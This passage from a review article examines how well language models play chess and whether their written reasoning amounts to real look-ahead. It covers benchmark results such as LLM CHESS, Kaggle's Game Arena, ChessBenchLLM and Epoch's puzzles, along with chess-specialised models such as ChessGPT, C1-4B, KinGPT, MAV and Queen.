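| 6 | After 5...Bxf3 6. Qxf3, White threatens mate on f7. 6...Nf6 fails because White's pawn on e5 takes the knight. White is winning. | Misread: the pawn on e5 is Black's, and 6...Nf6 stops the mate |
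| 7 | Play 5. h3. | A good move |

Steps 1 to 5 fit the definition of search given earlier. They contain two candidate moves, Black's replies, and evaluations of the resulting positions. Step 4 drops the first candidate and returns to the second.

A network can look ahead more easily in writing than in a single forward pass, where information moves through a fixed number of layers. Leela's look-ahead within a single pass faded after about seven moves. A reasoning model runs a new forward pass for every token it writes, and each pass has access to the text so far. Once the model has written that 5. Nxe5 loses a knight for a pawn, later passes can use that conclusion without working it out again.

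But the text contains no board, so after each imagined move the model has to work out the new position from the old one, much as GPT-2 had to with game records. Step 6 contains a mistake in this tracking. It does no harm here because 5. h3 is a good move anyway, so a grader who looked only at the move would miss it.

Even when the text is correct, the model may not have calculated. Chess books often cover these lines, so the model could have reproduced steps 2 to 5 from memory.

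### Does the written line decide the move?

A written line counts as planning only if it helps determine the move. Players often answer a bishop on g4 with h3, so 5. h3 may already be the network's most likely move before it writes anything. In that case, the seven steps would describe the move without helping to determine it.

A model's text can also disagree with its move. Wen and colleagues give examples from GPT-5, and in one game of noughts and crosses a model wrote an impossible plan but made the best move.

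Experimenters could test whether the text matters by interfering with it:

1. Stop the reasoning after step 3, when 5. Nxe5 still looks good, and make the model choose. If it relies on the text, it should play 5. Nxe5.
2. Replace step 4 with a false statement that White stays a pawn up after 5...Nxe5. If the model still chooses 5. h3 without comment, step 4 probably didn't decide the move. If it points out the error, it has at least rechecked the line.

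For comparison, the experimenters would need to know how often the model plays 5. h3 without any reasoning. Outsiders can run these tests only on models whose reasoning they can read and edit, mostly those with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1.

The studies of full games described below varied what the model saw and how much it reasoned, but did not interfere with the reasoning in this way. They can show that reasoning helps, but not which written line mattered.

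### Asking for the board

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Each move is a separate conversation with no record of earlier moves. The model has three commands, which show the board as a grid of chess symbols, list the legal moves, and make a move.

The model has ten exchanges to make a move and three attempts at each exchange. It loses the game if it runs out of either. A game that reaches 100 moves by each side is a draw.

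A model can get a list of legal moves at any turn, so it could finish every game by copying moves from the list, but many models failed to do this. The main comparison covers 44 models that scored above zero, with 30 games each. Another 35 entries, some of them different versions of the same model, lost every game by breaking the procedure, including reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. The averages below exclude these 35 entries.

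| How the game ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| The random player gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| The model broke the procedure | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The reasoning models in this group never lost to the random player by checkmate. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 games. The other models almost never won, even when they followed the procedure.

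### Broken procedure and bad chess

The overall score, which counts a draw as half a win, combines two kinds of failure, breaking the procedure and playing bad chess. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 never broke the procedure in its 30 games, but it played badly, drawing 27, losing two by checkmate and winning one. The games lasted 195 half-moves on average, out of a possible 200, so it usually moved its pieces around until the limit without checkmating an opponent that gives pieces away.

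DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, lost 60% of its games by breaking the procedure, won 23.3% and drew the rest. That means it won more than half of the games it finished, though those may have been the easier ones. GPT-4o still scored higher overall, 48% against 32%, because a draw by aimless moves scores more than a loss for a badly formatted answer.

Another experiment supports the view that DeepSeek-R1's score understates its chess ability. Kolasani and colleagues had it propose moves alongside two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, while another OpenAI model combined the proposals into a final answer. All games now ended normally, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of DeepSeek-R1, the score rose from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1-mini can't have contributed much of the chess ability, because it won no games in the same arrangement without a reasoning model.

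The study's "instruction-following" failures include illegal moves as well as formatting errors. Across 76 models, 62% of individual errors were invalid commands and 38% were illegal moves. Some models chose an illegal move even though the list of legal moves was already in the conversation. This is a different problem from that of the GPT-2 models, which had to infer the legal moves from a game record.

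### Changing what the model sees

Kolasani and colleagues repeated the games against the random player with two reasoning models at their low settings, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| What the model sees | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Normal procedure | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, no need to ask | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| FEN instead of chess symbols | 63.3% | 95.0% |
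| FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Normal procedure plus all previous moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

The board format made a large difference to o4-mini and almost none to Grok, so part of o4-mini's weakness in the normal procedure came from the input. Training text probably contains many more FEN lines than boards drawn in chess symbols, and FEN also gives the castling rights, which the drawn board lacks.

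Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok's result by 27 percentage points and o4-mini's by eight. The paper's main text reports a gain for o4-mini, but that compares a FEN board without the list to a drawn board with it. With only 30 games per setting, the eight-point drop could be due to chance. Grok's drop is less likely to be, and it suggests that Grok's performance depended heavily on having a program track the rules.

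Including the previous moves in the prompt reduced blunders, which the study defines as moves that lower the estimated winning chances by at least 30 percentage points. Blunders fell from 9.1% to 3.5% of Grok's moves and from 11.2% to 1.6% of o4-mini's. A chess engine that has the full position gains almost nothing from the previous moves. The language models may have used them to correct a misreading of the board, or they may play better when the prompt looks more like the game records in their training data, as GPT-4o did when it had to copy out the game before choosing a move.

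### A rating of 758

Kolasani and colleagues estimated the best models' ratings by playing them against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Dragon's makers equate level 1 with a rating of 250 on the website Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points. o3 at its low setting did best, with an estimated rating of 758, compared with about 611 for the average Chess.com player.

One number describes these results badly. Applying the rating formula to each level separately, and adding the study's 35 points for always playing Black, gives very different answers:

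| Opponent | Nominal rating | o3's score | Implied rating for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon, level 1 | 250 | 81.8% | 546 |
| Dragon, level 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 948 |
| Dragon, level 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 806 |

A player rated 758 should beat level 1 almost every time and score a little under half against level 5, but o3's score hardly fell from level 1 to level 5. One likely reason is that the study counted a game as a loss whenever OpenAI's servers took more than ten minutes to answer. These losses don't depend on the opponent's strength, so they lower the score most against opponents the model would otherwise beat. The nominal ratings of Dragon's levels may also be inaccurate.

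### Kaggle's Game Arena

Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 for language models to play games against each other. In chess, the models receive the position as text, without a list of legal moves or access to an engine. A model that makes an illegal move gets up to three more attempts and loses the game if they all fail.

The arena opened with a knockout event for eight models. According to Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, Kaggle seeded the models by their results in preliminary matches. In the final, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none.

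A knockout is a poor way to rank players, since a model can be eliminated by losing one short match. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presents the event as an exhibition and bases the ranking on a separate competition in which every pair of models plays more than a hundred times. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were first and second in all the rankings by February 2026, when Kaggle added poker and the party game Werewolf.

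Google owns Kaggle and also makes the Gemini models, so independent results are useful. Gemini models also led an independent ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, in April 2026, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Gemini 3.1 Pro led its "Reasoning" table with 1869, and Gemini 3 Pro led its "Continuation" table with 1810.

A ranking based only on games between language models shows which model is strongest, but not how strong any of them is compared with people. The predicted results would be the same if every rating were 500 points higher.

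### Standings in late 2026

The independent site ChessBenchLLM links its ratings to human ones by including opponents with fixed ratings. Among them are the Maia networks, which have played thousands of games on Lichess, and an engine called Eubos. A model receives the position in FEN and as a drawn board, all previous moves, and any reasoning it wrote earlier in the game, so it can follow a plan from one move to the next. These are some of the ratings in a late-2026 version of ChessBenchLLM's table:

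| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | October 2026 | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
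| Claude Opus 5.5, high | September 2026 | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5, medium | August 2025 | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 |

The order of the top models is uncertain because their intervals overlap, and four games give almost no information about Claude Opus 5.5's strength. The table shows more clearly that GPT-6 Astra is stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

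General progress in language models didn't automatically bring better chess. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was released in 2023, and the first model with a clearly higher rating was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which is rated 1963 at its high setting. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is rated only about 500 at its highest setting. Three years after its release, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still the strongest model in the table that doesn't reason in writing.

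The site's author expects the models to do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting recurring weaknesses.

### What a second illegal move costs

ChessBenchLLM gives a model one chance to replace an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. The site cites the rules of FIDE, which count illegal moves over the whole game. If the site counts them in the same way, and errors are independent, the chance of getting through *n* moves with a legal-move rate of *p* is

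```
p^n + n × (1 − p) × p^(n−1)
```

For 40 moves at a rate of 95%, this gives about 40%, so the model would forfeit about 60% of games of that length. In Kaggle's Game Arena, which allows four attempts at every move, it would forfeit about one game in 4,000. The same model could therefore be near the bottom of one ranking and do reasonably well in the other.

The effect is strongest at the bottom of the table. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is rated 201, below the 400 that the site assigns to a player choosing random legal moves. GPT-5 probably rates lower because it attempts illegal moves, not because its legal moves are worse. Its first attempt is legal 91.9% of the time, which gives it only about a 15% chance of lasting 40 moves.

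Stronger reasoning models also forfeit games. On 2 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played two games against GPT-5.1, with both models at their high settings. According to the list of games on ChessBenchLLM, Claude lost the first on move 27 because of illegal moves. It lost the second by checkmate on move 35, and neither side made an illegal move in that game. Both losses count the same in a rating.

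### Why 758 and 1800 are on different scales

The 758 rating for o3 and the estimate of 1800 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are not directly comparable, because the first is based on Dragon's levels and their supposed equivalents on Chess.com, and the second on weakened versions of Stockfish. The difference therefore doesn't show that chess ability fell by 1,000 points in two years.

The random player has very different ratings on the two scales. Kolasani and colleagues calculated a rating of −122 from its games against Dragon. ChessBenchLLM assigns it 400 because that is the lowest possible Lichess rating.

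The two models also played under different conditions. The 2023 model continued a game record, which suited its training. In the main LLM CHESS experiments, o3 always played Black and had to request the board with the right command. It then saw a diagram of the board without the earlier moves. It also lost on time if the server was slow.

ChessBenchLLM rates both models on one scale, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct about 300 points ahead of o3 and their intervals overlapping slightly. So the older model was probably better at chess, but by far less than 1,000 points. This comparison is also imperfect, because the ChessBenchLLM table doesn't give a reasoning setting for o3, and Kolasani and colleagues used the low one.

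### New puzzles

Full games mix many easy decisions with a few hard ones. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, isolates the hard ones in 100 positions that appear in no other source. To create them, a program made six random moves for each side and then had weakened versions of Stockfish play on. Full-strength Stockfish picked out positions with a single best move that the weakened player had missed. The program discarded those where the answer was an obvious capture.

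The model receives a FEN line and may write up to a million tokens before it names a move. When Epoch published the puzzles on 10 December 2025, every leading model had solved fewer than 40% of them. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 64%, the best of 55 results in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch released a second version of the test on 14 October 2026 and considers the new scores broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

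Epoch AI also gave a sample of 20 puzzles to each of five human players. Two, rated 2400 and 2035 by the US Chess Federation, each solved 75%. Players rated 2265 and 1700 solved about half, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. Models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on the sampled puzzles than on the full set, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% on the full set might correspond to nearly 59% on the sample. Because each player tried only 20 puzzles, a player's true success rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

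GPT-5.6 Sol therefore solves these puzzles about as well as strong club players. It can't have found the answers in its training data, and the selection removes many positions where the obvious move is right. Solving them is better evidence of calculation than winning from a familiar opening, though a model that had learned very general tactical patterns might also do well.

In full games, the same model has a rating of only 1587 on ChessBenchLLM at its high setting. One reason may be that a few bad moves can lose a game, while each mistake on a puzzle test lowers the score by only one point. The model may also reason less in full games, since few people would pay for a million tokens per move.

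### More reasoning with the same model

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size and training data. Comparing one model at several reasoning settings comes much closer. Kolasani and colleagues did this with two of OpenAI's models:

| Reasoning setting | o4-mini against the random player | o4-mini against Dragon, level 1 | o3-mini against Dragon, level 1 |
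|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.9% | 30.3% | 10.6% |
| Medium | 84.3% | 53.8% | 39.5% |
| High | 96.1% | 61.1% | 67.7% |

o4-mini wrote about 680 tokens per move at the low setting and about 5,700 at the high setting. The gains against Dragon may be larger than they appear, because slow answers counted as losses and were more common at higher settings. Better moves account for at least part of the improvement. Between the low and medium settings, o4-mini's blunders fell from 11.2% to 4.2% of its moves, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%.

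Running several copies of a model side by side helped less. When three copies of o4-mini at the low setting proposed answers and one at the medium setting combined them, they did slightly better than a single copy at the medium setting. With five copies proposing answers, they did slightly worse than the single copy. This fits the idea that a model gains more from building on its earlier reasoning than from producing more independent suggestions, but each arrangement played only about 30 games.

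ChessBenchLLM has similar comparisons for newer models. The last column shows how often the first attempt at a move was legal.

| Model | Settings compared | Rating | Legal first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal → medium | 201 → 1085 | 91.9% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | medium → high | 623 → 1963 | 95.2% → 99.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | low → medium | 649 → 1866 | 94.6% → 97.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low → high | 1225 → 1587 | 98.9% → 98.7% |
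| GPT-6 Astra | medium → high | 1864 → 1996 | 99.2% → 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | low → extra high | 523 → 501 | 98.0% → 96.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained more than 1,300 points at a higher setting. Some of the gain must come from forfeiting fewer games, since by the formula above its chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one rises from 42% to 99%. But legality alone can't explain its rating of 1963, because a Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 and never breaks the rules is rated lower. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 360 points without making fewer illegal moves, so it must have chosen better legal ones.

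GPT-5.5 is an exception. Its rating didn't improve from the low setting to the highest, although its games cost roughly eight times as much, about the same increase as for Gemini 3 Pro. The model may have repeated the same misreadings of the board in the additional text. For GPT-6 Astra, the intervals overlap too much to establish a gain.

When a model does improve at a higher reasoning setting, the improvement comes from the additional computation and text. The company has not retrained the model between settings, so it can't have memorised more games or learned more patterns. Its reasoning is therefore at least sometimes more than a commentary on a move it has already chosen.

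The useful part of the reasoning text may not be a search. A model could also improve by listing the pieces correctly, noticing that its king is in check, or checking its intended move for a single obvious reply, which is a very short look-ahead. The large gains in legality suggest that much of the benefit comes from reading the board carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain is harder to explain that way, and its reasoning would be a good place to try deleting or altering individual lines. Another approach is to train models to write their search in a fixed form, so that a program can check every position in it.

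## Language models trained on puzzles, engine moves and search

General-purpose models learn chess from the games and chess writing in their training text. Some researchers have instead trained language models specifically on chess puzzles, an engine's answers, written explanations or whole search trees. A strong result from such a model doesn't show that it has learned to calculate, because it may have learned Stockfish's moves in training or be getting them from a program that runs alongside it.

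### ChessGPT and ChessLLM

*ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned RedPajama, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, on 17.5 million Lichess games, 3 million games between engines, 3.2 million puzzles, about 8,000 books and 245,000 games with written comments.

ChessGPT tracked the pieces well. In a test like Toshniwal and colleagues', the model had to complete a move given its starting square. In real games, ChessGPT's base version named a legal destination square 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 52% for RedPajama.

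The model's choice of moves depended heavily on the prompt. When Feng and colleagues gave it game records in which the next move could be checkmate, it found the mate 26.5% of the time. When they added a comment in curly brackets saying that the player could mate in one, this rose to 71.4%. The comment makes the task easier by revealing that a mate exists, but the model could evidently find many mates that it didn't play when it was just continuing a game. A version tuned for conversation did about equally well with and without the comment (56.8% and 59.4%).

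The players' stated ratings, however, hardly affected ChessGPT's moves. On a scale where random moves score about 50, it scored 59.4 with ratings of 700 to 1000 in the prompt and 59.8 with ratings of 2700 to 3000. Feng and colleagues suggest that it learned one average style of play for all levels.

ChessLLM, which another group presented in 2025, had much narrower training. Ethan Tang's *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that its developers fine-tuned a different 3-billion-parameter model on positions paired with Stockfish's best move. ChessLLM gave a legal move on the first attempt 99.11% of the time, which by the earlier formula means a 70% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row. But in its rated games it had up to ten attempts at each move, so illegal moves had very little effect on its results.

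Its rating is less certain. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, cite a figure of 1788, while Ethan Tang calculated 1530 from the results of its matches against Stockfish's three weakest levels. The developers had updated the rating after every game:

```
rating change = K × (result − expected score)
```

A rating calculated this way depends on the starting value and on K, which they did not disclose. They also did not release the model or its training data, so outsiders cannot test how well it handles positions unlike those it learned from.

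### Where reinforcement learning stalled

Copying Stockfish's moves gives a model no practice in reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and a program rewards good answers. This method had worked well in mathematics, and Hwang and colleagues tried it on chess puzzles with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a position and a list of the legal moves, and wrote eight answers. Training then made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

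They compared two rewards:

```
sparse reward = 1 if the move is the puzzle's solution, otherwise 0
dense reward  = estimated winning chances after the move
```

The estimates came from Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. With the sparse reward, two of the three models learned nothing useful. This is a known risk of the method, because if all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. The dense reward avoids this by distinguishing bad moves from terrible ones.

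Even with the dense reward, the models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles completely. On the same 10,000 puzzles, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had solved 66.5% from game records. Hwang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning two of the models on about 1,000 examples of OpenAI o3's reasoning before the reinforcement learning. These models wrote fuller analyses but solved no more puzzles, and one got worse.

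Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of chess knowledge. Before training, none of the models ever gave the correct FEN line after a sequence of one to five moves. The versions tuned to follow instructions picked the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In their view, reinforcement learning strengthens abilities that a model already has, and these models had too little chess ability to strengthen.

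The reasoning in their examples supports this. In one position, White can take an undefended rook with Qxd4. The trained 7-billion-parameter model writes that White has two queens, although White has only one, and lists Qxd4 among the defensive moves. It then plays Qxd5, which loses the queen for a pawn.

Even the 25% to 30% may overstate what the models learned about chess, because the list of legal moves used standard notation, which marks checks with + and checkmates with #. In another example, a model describes Black's king as being in the centre when it is in the corner, then correctly plays Qg7#. A model that had only learned to prefer moves ending in # would play the same move. The marks might also help explain why the models learned nothing without the list, and much less when the moves were in coordinate notation, which lacks them. Hwang and colleagues think the models did better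 with standard notation because they had seen more of it in earlier training. Removing the marks from the list would test whether the models relied on them.

Training also lasted only 150 steps of 128 positions each, or one pass through 19,200 examples. The models might have improved with longer training.

### Stockfish's lines in Gemini's words

Some of the researchers behind ChessQA tried to supply the missing knowledge first. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, trained a model called C1-4B in four steps:

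1. Stockfish calculates the best line for a puzzle.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives the line, together with hints such as the puzzle's tactical theme, and explains the solution in 4 to 10 sentences. Its instructions are to write as if it were discovering the solution itself.
3. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, learns to reproduce about 39,000 of these explanations. It receives only the position, a list of the pieces and a list of the legal moves.
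4. The model practises on about 40,000 other puzzles and receives a reward of 1 whenever its move matches Stockfish's.

Before this training, Qwen3-4B found the right first move in almost none of 900 test puzzles. It found the move in 40.9% of them after the third step and 48.1% after the fourth, so reinforcement learning helped once earlier training had raised the model's accuracy. These results are not comparable with the 25% to 30% above, because Hwang and colleagues required the whole solution.

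C1-4B outperformed Gemini 3 Flash, which found 40.8% of the moves when it solved the puzzles itself. Gemini had supplied only the wording of the explanations, and Stockfish had supplied the moves, which makes this result less surprising. GPT-5 did far better than either, with 76.7%, but wrote about 12,200 tokens per puzzle, compared with C1-4B's 178.

Tang and colleagues claim that C1-4B's explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how it chose its move, but their results don't establish this. The reward depended only on the move, so a false explanation that ended in the right move received the same reward as a true one. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 explanations, accuracy dropped from about 20% to 16.3% when Gemini's explanations weren't written as if it were discovering the solution. The content of the explanations therefore seems to affect what the model learns, but this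 doesn't show that the trained model relies on its own text when it chooses a move.

### KinGPT's challenge

Ethan Tang argues that results like these mostly reflect pattern matching. To show how far a model can get without explanations, he trained KinGPT, a language model with just 25 million parameters, only on positions and best moves. It reads and writes one character at a time and gives its move immediately.

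He trained three versions and tested them on 300 puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves. He counted each of the solver's moves as a separate position, which gave 600 positions. Half of these were mates in one, because the longer puzzles also end with a mate in one.

| Model | Chess training | Best move found | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
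| KinGPT-Beaver | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT-Chimera | both of the above | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | games, puzzles and chess writing | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| RedPajama | none beyond its general training text | 1.2% | 19.3% |

KinGPT found about three times as many of the best moves as ChessGPT, with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Ethan Tang had removed the test positions from the training puzzles, so KinGPT hadn't memorized their answers. But the test positions were the same kind it had trained on. Each contained a forced mate, and the 13 million puzzle positions must include many with nearly the same mating pattern. ChessGPT had also learned from puzzles, but they were a small part of its training.

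The results show that a high puzzle score doesn't require broad knowledge of chess or written reasoning. They don't show that other models get their scores in the same way, or that KinGPT only matches patterns. Researchers found look-ahead within a single forward pass of Leela's network on puzzles of this kind, and KinGPT might have learned some too. Ethan Tang did not examine KinGPT's activations, but other researchers could, since he has published the model and it is about as large as the smaller of Karvonen's two.

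Woodpecker trained on 244 times as many positions as Beaver, so Beaver's 2.2% is not a fair comparison of engine games with puzzles. Beaver trained on 25 billion characters, so if each example is about 80 characters long, it was trained on every position more than 5,000 times. That much repetition makes a model more likely to memorise its examples, and Beaver's answers were mostly illegal. Ethan Tang acknowledges that Beaver's failure doesn't discredit ChessLLM, which trained on far more engine moves. A better experiment would train one model on puzzles and another on the same number of positions from games, then test each model on both types of position.

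He also compared KinGPT-Chimera with C1-4B on 20 tactical themes. KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time, while C1-4B had scored 53.6% in its developers' tests. The two models solved different samples of puzzles, and KinGPT also got credit for alternative moves that forced mate just as quickly. KinGPT had also trained on more than 150 times as many puzzle positions. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat C1-4B's score alone as evidence that its explanations help it find moves.

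ChessGPT's results also depended on the test. When Ethan Tang told the model how many moves it needed to mate, its accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, a far smaller gain than Feng and colleagues had seen. He concludes that its abilities are brittle. But his test differed from theirs. He gave the model a FEN line instead of a game record and put the hint before the position instead of after it, and half of his positions needed more than one move to mate.

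### A program that checks the answers

Ethan Tang recommends leaving the language model as it is and having a program check its moves. In his version of this verifier loop, the model has up to ten attempts. If a move is illegal, the program lists the legal ones. If a move is legal but doesn't bring the mate closer, according to Stockfish, the program rejects it and lists the other legal moves.

This raised RedPajama's share of legal answers from 19.3% to 95.3% and its share of best moves from 1.2% to 21.2%. Ethan Tang describes these gains as comparable to those from ChessGPT's training, at a fraction of the cost.

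The gain in legality mostly shows that RedPajama can copy a move from a list. The gain in accuracy is no better than chance. In a position with 40 legal moves, a program that picked ten times at random would find the single best one 22% of the time:

```
1 − (39/40)^10 ≈ 0.22
```

Stockfish supplies the chess ability in this arrangement, since it has already computed the best move and could play it immediately. ChessGPT-Base found the best move 33.8% of the time in the loop, while ten independent attempts included it 58.7% of the time, so the feedback seems to have hindered the model.

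### Search outside the model and search in its text

A language model contributes more when it proposes moves for a search to examine. *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) compares four ways of solving puzzles with a mate in three. The search is Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Leela uses:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, most common of 20 answers | 10% |
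| Search alone, 50 simulations | 1% |
| Search alone, 10,000 simulations | 33% |
| Search limited to the model's proposals, 50 simulations | 74% |

The model rarely found the solution by itself, but its proposals were good enough to spare the search most of the bad moves.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a search without the chess program that normally determines which moves are legal. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model called MAV on text from chess and three other board games. MAV has the design of a Gemini language model but was not trained on ordinary language.

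MAV can do three jobs. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position. It can also list the legal moves with the winning chances after each, and it can name the best one. The training values for chess came from Stockfish, whose evaluations the researchers converted into winning chances:

```
winning chances (%) = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)) − 1)
```

An advantage of one pawn gives a win percentage of 59%. The researchers divided the scale into 64 steps, each with its own token, so the model predicts a probability for every step. It might put nearly all the probability around 45% for a quiet move, but some near a loss and some near a win for a risky sacrifice.

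In the external version, a separate program runs the search:

1. MAV lists the legal moves in the current position and their values.
2. The program follows a line of moves, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried.
3. At the end of the line, MAV writes out the next position and evaluates the moves there.
4. The program passes the result back up the line and starts again.
5. When its budget runs out, it chooses a move based on all the lines it has examined.

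If MAV writes a position in an invalid format, the program avoids that line from then on. Schultz and colleagues report that the program plays at grandmaster level when it considers about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that also combined a network with search, used about 10,000 simulations, and traditional engines examine up to millions of positions. The grandmaster claim is based on games against other engines, so it has the same weakness as other engine-based ratings.

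In the internal version, the model does the search itself, without an outside program. The researchers trained it to write out a search tree as text and then choose a move. The prompt sets the breadth (how many moves to consider in each position) and the depth (how many moves to look ahead). A tree with breadth 4 and depth 3 contains 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 positions, not counting the starting one. The largest tree, with breadth 5 and depth 3, would contain 155 and was too long to use in training.

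Playing strength increased smoothly with the size of the tree. In one example, MAV without search rates a move to d6 highest, while the version that writes a tree finds the only winning move, a capture on g6.

Both versions fit the definition of planning used here, though the evidence differs. In the external version, the searched lines determine the move because the program computes its choice from them. In the internal version, the model could write a tree and then ignore it, but larger trees would then be unlikely to improve its play. The knowledge of which positions are good still comes from Stockfish. The model adds the ability to apply that knowledge to positions several moves ahead without a chess program to keep track of the board.

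### Queen

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connects a language model directly to a chess network. The combined model, Queen, has about 4 billion parameters in three parts. BT5, a Leela network with 240 million parameters, reads the position. SmolLM3-3B, an ordinary language model, writes the explanation and names the move. Between them, 16 trainable blocks let the language model use BT5's activations while it writes.

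These blocks contain no chess knowledge at first, so the researchers trained them on questions that a program can answer. The first questions are about which piece is on a square, and later ones cover legal moves, captures and checks. The hardest cover the same things for the position after up to eight moves. The researchers kept both networks fixed during this stage, so the training could only improve the connection between them. By the end, the model answered at least 96% of each type of question correctly.

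Bhaskar and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which it had a rating of 1782. Seven rounds of what they call search distillation raised this to 2697. Each round works like this:

1. The current model analyses a position and proposes three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst.
2. The model analyses the three positions that result. If it makes a mistake in one of them, the process starts again from there.
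3. A second language model combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
4. Stockfish compares the main line of the new explanation with the model's original line, and the researchers keep the explanation only if the line has improved.
5. They fine-tune the model on 150,000 to 283,000 of these explanations.

This resembles minimax, with written explanations instead of numerical values. Each round trains the model to write directly what it could previously work out only by analysing the following positions separately. Since those analyses include what it learned in the previous round, the process can gradually extend how far ahead it analyses. Queen uses no external search during a game. Stockfish's corrections must account for part of the improvement, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not run the process without them to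 measure how much.

The final rating comes from 32 games against eight engines rated between 1978 and 2865 on the Lichess scale. With so few games, the 95% interval is roughly 160 points either way if there are no draws. Queen's rating is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the 2730 that the paper gives for the median grandmaster, and the drop from 2539 to 2434 after one of the rounds may be chance. Queen's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol (2071) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201) is too large to be chance. C1-4B lost all 32 games, but even the weakest of these opponents is a strong player, so the result is little guide to how weak C1-4B is.

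### How much of Queen is Leela?

To find out what the Leela network contributes, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. The rating fell from 1782 to 514. The 514 isn't a real measurement, since the paper gives C1-4B the same rating for losing every game. They also ran this test before search distillation, so it doesn't show how the finished Queen would play without the network. A version without Leela might have learned a good deal from seven further rounds of training.

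At this early stage, the complete model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% without the network. With the network but without the training questions, the figure was 1.3%. The language model therefore needed both the network and the questions that trained it to read the network.

The later improvement of more than 900 points probably came from better use of what Leela already computes, which may include look-ahead. Leela itself probably didn't change, because the paper lists training settings only for the other parts. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations don't seem to have been an important source of chess ability. When the researchers replaced them with template sentences based on Stockfish's analysis, the resulting version had a higher rating than Queen at each of the first four stages, reaching 2497 against Queen's 2346.

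Queen might just copy the move Leela would play and add an explanation. To test this, the researchers chose 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. Queen picked Leela's top move in 46.2% of them and a move outside Leela's top five in 14.7%. This rules out exact copying. But an imperfect copy would also differ from Leela most often where several moves are about equally good, and Queen plays worse than Leela's network alone. A better test would use positions where Leela's top move is a mistake, because Queen could improve on the network there by working through the lines it writes.

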